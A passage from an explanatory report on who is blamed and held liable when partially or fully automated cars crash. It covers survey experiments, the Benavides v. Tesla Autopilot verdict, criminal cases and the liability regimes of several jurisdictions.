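| 1 | 786 US online workers | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 US online workers | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | Imitation newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The studies in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* consistently support the title, but the size of the gap in blame varies. In the fifth study, whose sample most closely resembles a jury pool, the difference was only 2.6 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3. People who cite the paper for its title seldom mention how small the gap was in its best sample.

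A larger effect appeared in how much participants blamed the machine. In the second study, they gave the car or its maker 75.6 points of blame when the car was driving alone and failed to avoid the pedestrian. They gave it 59.5 when a human supervisor also failed to act, although the car had done exactly the same thing. This drop of 16 points is much what Elish's idea would predict.

### Blame for a driver who could hardly have reacted

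Awad and colleagues told participants that the second driver had not intervened, but not whether a person could have done so in time. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) added that information in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each person one of five stories. In every story, a car that had been driving itself well for a long time suddenly signalled for the driver to take over, the driver failed and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, choosing a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

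Participants recognised that a distracted driver would be less aware of the road and less able to take control. They still held the driver mainly responsible. On a 100-point scale, the estimated blame was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the car's maker. The driver's perceived ability to prevent the crash made no detectable difference to the blame. Rating one driver 50 points less able than another would reduce the blame by at most about 12 points, according to the 99% confidence interval. Participants gave about the same blame to a driver whose mind had wandered as to one who had chosen to read the news.

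Beckers and his co-authors call this mismatch a culpability gap and think so much blame may be unreasonable. But many participants justified it by saying that the driver had chosen to use the system and knew, or should have known, that it needed supervision. The same argument applied to the driver with epilepsy, who was responsible because of an earlier choice. It works fairly well for the driver who read the news but badly for the daydreamer, because people don't choose to let their minds wander, and automation makes mind-wandering more likely. Most participants had rarely or never used partial automation, so they may not have known how hard it is to supervise.

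*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) did not find the expected relationship between how often drivers took over from a partially automated car and how responsible they felt. It did find tentative signs that drivers felt less responsible when they intervened only slightly. A supervisor who has done almost nothing may therefore feel hardly responsible for a crash that outsiders blame on her.

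### When the machine acts alone

People usually judge a machine more harshly than a human when only one of them is driving. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 259 people in China about a supermarket vehicle that swerved to avoid another car and killed a pedestrian. Blame ratings averaged 5.24 out of 10 for a human driver and 6.73 for a fully automated vehicle, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who judged the machine would give a higher rating than one who judged the human about 66% of the time.

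In an earlier Chinese experiment by Liu and Du (2022), 325 participants considered crashes of a semi-automated car caused by either the human or the automation. They blamed the automation and its maker more than the human, by 7.92 to 7.42 out of 10. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* announced a similar finding, and its headline seems to contradict Awad and colleagues.

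Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine that had both made mistakes in the same crash, while Liu and Du compared a crash caused by a human with one caused by a machine. Both results can be true, because people may hold a machine to a higher standard than a human but blame it less when a human behind the wheel should have stopped it.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found evidence for half of this explanation. In their experiments, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether each was human or machine. But participants did not generally judge machines more harshly; they blamed whoever had broken a rule. This may be because a clear breach leaves less room for other considerations. In Chu and colleagues' story, by contrast, another car's sudden lane change set off the crash, and participants had to decide how much to expect of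 a driver facing bad luck.

Some people blame even those who have no control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, including people in China and South Korea. Participants held the occupant of a driverless car more responsible for injuring a pedestrian than the passenger of an ordinary taxi, though neither was driving. This was true whether the occupant owned the car or was a robotaxi passenger. A robotaxi has no driver to blame and the passenger is the nearest human, so the moral crumple zone may include passengers.

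### From ratings to verdicts

Researchers have made opposite predictions from this kind of evidence. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient on carmakers when a supervising driver also made a mistake, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. Marchant (2020) predicted that jurors would be particularly harsh on autonomous vehicles and award more punitive damages. Both could be right if the first prediction applies to driver assistance and the second to robotaxis.

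Too few cases have reached a verdict to show whether jurors assign blame as participants in these experiments do. CarExpert's *California jury finds against plaintiff in Tesla Autopilot case* reports that the jury in an early Autopilot trial awarded the injured driver nothing, and that jurors said afterwards that distraction was to blame and Tesla had given clear warnings. Carrier Management (2025) reported that a Florida jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla in 2025. Jurors also hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, whereas most participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs alone and lose nothing by being wrong.

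Even judges, with their legal training, tend to blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 trial judges, mostly in the United States, a case in which a taxi hit a pedestrian because glare had interfered with either the driver's vision or the car's sensors. The judges learned that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates. One group of 531 divided the fault between the taxi and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and glancing at her phone, and they assigned more of it to the taxi when it was self-driving. The other judges awarded more for pain and suffering when the taxi was self-driving, though the injury was identical.

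Even a small shift in blame can determine whether a pedestrian is compensated. In the three states where the first group worked, a pedestrian who is more than half at fault recovers nothing. A pedestrian with $10,000 in losses would receive $5,100 if the judge found her 49% at fault, but nothing if the judge found her 51% at fault.

A much larger experiment in South Korea tests whether the legal setting changes people's judgements. Cho and colleagues registered a plan, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025), for 4,200 people to judge crashes in legal language. They later added 2,000 people who judged the same crashes in everyday words, and finished collecting answers in March 2026. If the two groups' judgements differ, ratings of "blame" from ordinary surveys will be a poor guide to what a court would decide.

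Surveys cannot establish who deserves blame. Calling a judgement biased requires a standard for the right answer, which has to come from ethics or law. Such a standard is easiest to defend for the judges' awards for pain, because an identical injury hurts equally whoever caused it. It is harder to defend for fault because, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, people might reasonably expect more of an advanced machine than of a human, or blame its maker to encourage improvements. Beckers and colleagues also rely on a moral premise, that responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome.

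Jurors decide what a particular driver deserves, so a survey showing that most people would blame her is no evidence against her. Evidence about how quickly people can take over from automation is relevant because it helps show what she could have done. Beckers and colleagues did not tell their participants about research on supervising automation, and they consider it an open question whether doing so would have changed how participants assigned blame. An expert witness can tell a jury how long drivers take to regain control, and that more than a quarter of the drivers in Volvo's experiment hit an object they were looking at.

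## How courts and statutes assign liability

An injured person can win damages in a civil court only on a recognised legal ground. One such ground is negligence, which requires her to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and injured her as a result. A driver who reads his phone at the wheel is negligent, and so is a company that releases braking software without testing it in the dark.

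Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In American product law, she must still prove that the product was defective because the unit was badly made, the design was unsafe or the warnings were inadequate. A flaw in a release of driving software is most naturally a design defect, since every car that runs the release has it.

### Two tests for a defective design

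*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out Florida's two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product, used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

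The risk-utility test resembles a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if

$$\text{its cost}\;<\;\text{the fall in the chance of harm}\times\text{the size of the harm}$$

Suppose a camera that watches the driver costs $150 a car and lowers the chance of a fatal crash over the car's life from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the camera reduces the expected loss by $200 a car, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. If the camera cost $250, leaving it out would look reasonable. Jurors don't have to do this calculation, but lawyers argue about every term in it.

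Claimants suing over learned software can use the consumer-expectations test without explaining what went wrong inside a neural network. If they use the risk-utility test, they need an alternative design, and an expert can describe a missing camera much more easily than a better set of weights.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

In Benavides v. Tesla, a federal jury decided a claim over a fatal Autopilot crash for the first time. Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there. McGee held the car at about 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake.

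According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

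The court order records that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car sounded no warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, a distance the car would cover in 11 seconds at that speed.

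Benavides's family and Angulo argued that the car lacked three features:

- **A limit on where Autopilot works.** Tesla's manual said that the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on elsewhere. A digital map could have prevented this.
- **Camera-based driver monitoring.** The car judged attention by sensing hands on the steering wheel. In three months Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, and he often got it back by putting the car in park and then in drive again. He had already had one lockout on the trip that ended in the crash.
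- **Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.** Tesla had designed its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one beyond a junction.

### Both sides' arguments

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee alone caused the crash, and that no car made in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Its expert had tested three other makers' 2019 cars at night, at about 60 mph, against the side of a stationary vehicle. Tesla said the tests showed none could have avoided the crash. McGee had testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. The claimants' own experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

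*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla's appeal, argues that a carmaker could reduce its legal risk by offering no driver assistance at all, even if driver assistance saves lives, because the claimants claimed only that a car with Autopilot needs the three features. The brief also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms.

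The claimants replied that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that Autopilot made carelessness more likely. Tesla had recorded each of McGee's 23 lockouts. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and General Motors already used maps to do so. McGee said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, though McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase.

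The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the design claim go to the jury because an injury can have more than one legal cause. It also let the jury hear the claim about warnings. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom answered that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard Tesla's claims about it.

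Tesla's case is stronger on automatic braking, because nobody identified a 2019 car that would have braked in those conditions, than on the map, which another carmaker was already using. But the map is less closely linked to the crash, since McGee could have driven the same road at the same speed, phone in hand, without Autopilot. The claimants only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. Research on how people supervise automation makes that plausible, but it can't establish what McGee would have done.

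### How the $243 million adds up

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the claimants for an undisclosed sum, but the jurors still had to decide his share. They valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and the remaining $59 million for Benavides's death. Under Florida's rules a defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed

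$$0.33\times129\text{ million}=42.57\text{ million}$$

dollars. Insurance Journal gives the split as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The other $86 million corresponds to McGee's share, but the claimants can't collect it from Tesla.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla says that its car met every industry standard and that a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages on nearly identical facts in Tesla v. Banner (2025). The punitive award is harder to defend than the finding of liability, because a company can design a product badly without showing the extreme disregard for life that Florida courts require for such an award.

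The size of the punitive award is also disputed. A Florida statute generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million, so the award stands. Applying it only to Tesla's share would allow about $128 million and cut the award by $72 million. The Chamber of Commerce objects that, under the judge's method, a company found 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and up to $3 million in punitive damages. It also argues that the US Constitution may require a punitive award no larger than Tesla's share of the compensation. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla claims that a pretrial agreement also imposes the three-times limit.

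Tesla could have avoided all this for much less. Fortune (2025) reported that it had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, where the case is pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award. A bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems failed in the Florida Senate in March 2026.

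Even if the verdict survives, it may not help many drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. The jury in the $243 million case put 67% of the fault on the driver. In most states, a driver with that share of the fault, or his family, recovers nothing from the carmaker.

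### Criminal law does not divide fault

A civil jury can split responsibility between a driver and a company, for example 67% and 33%, but a criminal court must convict or acquit each defendant and can try only those whom prosecutors charge. After the Tempe crash, an Arizona county attorney announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged the safety operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

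There are legitimate reasons for the difference. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and video showed that the operator was not watching the road. At Uber, many people contributed to the engineering and management decisions behind the crash, and it is hard to prove that any one of them was criminally negligent. But the only person convicted of a crime was the one with the least power over the design. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial examined the company's decisions.

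Companies are easier to prosecute for lying to the authorities about a crash than for the crash itself. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine over its false report about the San Francisco crash, but not for causing it. Prosecutors can establish who made a false statement and when, and can compare it with the company's own video.

### Approved medical devices

In the United States, strict premarket approval by the FDA can protect a medical device manufacturer from lawsuits by patients its product injures. In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter with this approval burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery, after his doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred his claims of negligence and strict liability. A federal statute prohibits states from imposing safety requirements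 on such devices that differ from or add to the FDA's, and the court treated a jury's verdict as such a requirement.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the court, reasoned that a jury sees only the patient a device has hurt, while the FDA also weighs the benefit to everyone the device helps. This is a fair point about trials, but it assumes that the agency knows about the danger when it approves the device. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads had premarket approval too, and their tendency to fracture became clear only after many patients had them. Courts dismissed most of the resulting claims because of Riegel, though Medtronic agreed in 2010 to pay $268 million to settle the litigation.

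Even under Riegel, patients can sue if the maker broke FDA requirements and state law imposes the same duty. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), an earlier case about a pacemaker, the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared only because it was substantially equivalent to an existing one. Most AI devices reach the market by that easier route, so their makers can generally still be sued. A pacemaker with a learned controller would need premarket approval, and its maker could expect protection under Riegel. It seems unsettled how far that protection extends to versions retrained under a change plan that the FDA approved in advance.

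Carmakers have no such general protection. Under federal vehicle law, meeting a safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability to injured people.

### Who pays first

Lawsuits can also be slow. The Card Sound Road crash happened in 2019, the verdict came in 2025, and the appeal is still undecided. Several legislatures have tried to get money to victims sooner by deciding in advance who must pay.

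| | Who pays the injured person first | Who can be fined or prosecuted | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida product claims | Whoever settles or loses the lawsuit, usually only for its own share | Drivers, for crimes and traffic offences; makers, under federal safety law | The claimant: a defect, an injury and the link between them |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, or the importer if the maker is outside the EU | Left to other laws | The claimant: the same three things, but courts must sometimes presume a defect or the link |
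| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, through compulsory insurance | Individuals, for negligent injury or killing; companies, through administrative fines | The claimant: that the vehicle's operation caused the harm |
| Britain, Acts of 2018 and 2024 | The vehicle's insurer | The company behind the self-driving system; its managers, in some cases of false or withheld safety information | The claimant: that the car caused the accident while driving itself |
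| China, 2026 draft | The carmaker would be liable while a Level 3 system is engaged | The carmaker would answer for traffic violations in that period | The main question would be whether the system was engaged |
| California notices | Not about compensation | The driverless-car company receives the notice | A police officer records the alleged violation |

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it at their own expense) is strictly liable for injuries that its operation causes. The injured person does not have to show a defect, and the keeper avoids liability only in cases such as force majeure. For automated driving, the legislature doubled the limit on this liability to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries. A Level 4 car must also have a human technical supervisor, and the keeper's insurance must cover that person.

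In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and may then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each self-driving system drives, and makes the person in the driver's seat immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is driving. The government can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. It is a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

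China's draft traffic law would settle the hardest case in dividing liability between driver and carmaker, Level 3 automation, where the driver may look away but must respond to a signal to take over. According to Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, the carmaker would be liable for crashes and traffic violations while the system is active. Who pays would then depend on when control returned to the driver. In the Card Sound Road crash, Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. If a Level 3 system did the same, a rule based only on whether the system was active at impact would blame a driver who had no time to act. A good rule would need to keep the carmaker liable for a reasonable period after the signal.

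Police in California can't give a traffic ticket to a driver when a car has none. Since July 2026 they have instead been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible for the car. The notice itself carries no fine, but the company must report it to the state's motor vehicle department, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. For a large robotaxi company, losing access to a city would be a far greater penalty than a fine of a few hundred dollars. But if officials don't act on the notices, the company will be punished less for running a red light than an ordinary driver would be.

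### How the EU treats a product that keeps learning

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and settles a long argument by defining software as a product, whether it comes in a car or is downloaded later. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product's safety. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm." This is close to the case for which Matthias thought nobody could be held responsible. The maker of an insulin pump that retrains itself on one patient's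 readings could not defend itself simply by showing that the pump was safe when it left the factory.

Under the old rules, courts judged a product as it was when the maker put it into circulation. Under the new rules, a maker that still controls the product, for example by sending it updates, is also responsible for defects that appear while it has that control. These include defects caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety. A robotaxi developer that can change its fleet's software therefore remains responsible for defects in each release.

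The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.
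- Even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

The last of these lets a claimant rely on showing that a defect is likely. That is a real change in some EU countries, including Germany, where courts ordinarily require something close to certainty. It could matter most for neural networks, whose errors even experts find hard to trace. The maker can still try to rebut the presumption.

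A maker still has one defence: it is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict or abolish this defence. Where it still applies, the maker of a learning system with an undiscoverable fault could owe nothing to a person the system injures.

Under the directive, Tesla would also have owed all of the compensation in Benavides instead of a third of it, because a maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party, such as a careless driver, contributes to the harm. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of the money from McGee. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, and European courts award much less for death and injury than American juries do.

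### One crash in three legal systems

Suppose a driverless taxi fails to recognise a cyclist at dusk and hits her. A taxi company runs the car, and a separate developer wrote the software. Her losses are one million in the local currency, and she was 20% at fault because she had no lights.

In Florida she would probably sue both companies. If a jury assigned 70% of the fault to the developer and 10% to the taxi company, she would receive $700,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the taxi company. If the taxi company had gone bankrupt and had no insurance, she could miss out on its $100,000. If she failed to prove negligence or a defect, she could get nothing.

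In Germany, the taxi company's insurer would pay the injured woman €800,000 once she had shown that the car's operation caused her injuries. She would not need an expert on neural networks to show this. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer, leaving the dispute over the software to two companies that can afford to litigate it.

In Britain, once the new system is in force, the insurer would pay £800,000 on proof that the car was driving itself and caused the accident. It too could then claim against the developer. The regulator could also investigate whether the software still met the conditions of its authorisation.

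The three results are similar because the cyclist won in Florida. They would differ if the fault were so obscure that no reasonable developer could have found it. In Florida she would have trouble proving negligence or a better alternative design, and would have to argue instead that ordinary consumers expect a driverless car to detect a cyclist. The German and British insurers would still pay, but might not be able to recover the money from anyone.

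### What insurers add

Victims can be paid first only if someone has the money to pay them. Before companies test driverless cars, California requires them to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. Under the Montreal Convention, airlines on international flights have long been liable for a passenger's death, up to a set amount, without proof of fault. Strict liability for robotaxis would extend this arrangement to people outside the vehicle.

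Insurers also have to price the risk, and the price can influence how companies behave. If fleets with better software pay lower premiums, a company can save money by improving its software even when no regulator is watching. But premiums are hard to set before there are any claims. When Jang first estimated crash rates for cities where Waymo had no record, using a standard statistical assumption, the plausible range covered several orders of magnitude. An insurer that based its premium on the low end could go bankrupt, and a premium based on the high end could keep safe cars off the road. Jang narrowed the range by assuming that cities differ less from one another, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

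Insurers have taken a side on who should be liable. An association whose members write nearly 63% of US property and casualty insurance signed the Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla.

### Does payment close the responsibility gap?

Strict liability can compensate a victim when nobody deserves blame, but it does not close the responsibility gap. A German insurer can pay an injured cyclist without admitting fault or ever finding out why the car failed to detect her.

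Private settlements can leave liability undecided even when someone probably is to blame. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported that Tesla settled another case over a death involving Autopilot in September 2026. In 2023 a Model S had hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the terms are confidential and that the agreement avoided a jury trial. The judge had already allowed a claim that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do. The family received a settlement, but no jury decided that claim.

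A contested trial can force a company to explain itself in a way that an insurance payment would not. Because Tesla refused to settle Benavides, its records of McGee's lockouts and its reasons for not using a map became public. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. After the trial, Tesla argued that the court had found no bad faith in its handling of the data, and that the dispute had unfairly turned the jury against it. According to Electrek, the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" violations.

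Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general legal principles like negligence and product liability can handle new technology, and that special statutes tend to favour established companies and go out of date. Benavides supports part of this, because Judge Bloom applied tests that long predate Autopilot and they fitted the facts well enough. But the claimants needed two experts and more than four years of litigation to reach a jury, and few people with a broken leg could do the same. Most victims may therefore have no practical way to use general principles, even if those principles are good enough to decide who is liable.

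*자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?* (설, 2026) reports a speech that Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the Korea Road Traffic Authority, gave at South Korea's National Assembly in August 2026. Kim argued that investigators should ask whether each party carried out its duties instead of asking who was driving. The manufacturer would have to disclose the system's limits and fix defects quickly, the safety manager would have to check the vehicle, and the maintenance company would have to look after the sensors. Criminal liability would also depend on whether each party met these duties, not simply on the outcome.

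This approach would have put the managers in Tempe who stopped assigning a second operator under the same scrutiny as the operator who looked away. It would work less well for Waymo's school-bus fault, for which perhaps no individual was to blame. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by making one named party responsible for testing how parts of the software work together. They could also require companies to publish the cause of a crash while letting them keep settlement amounts private.
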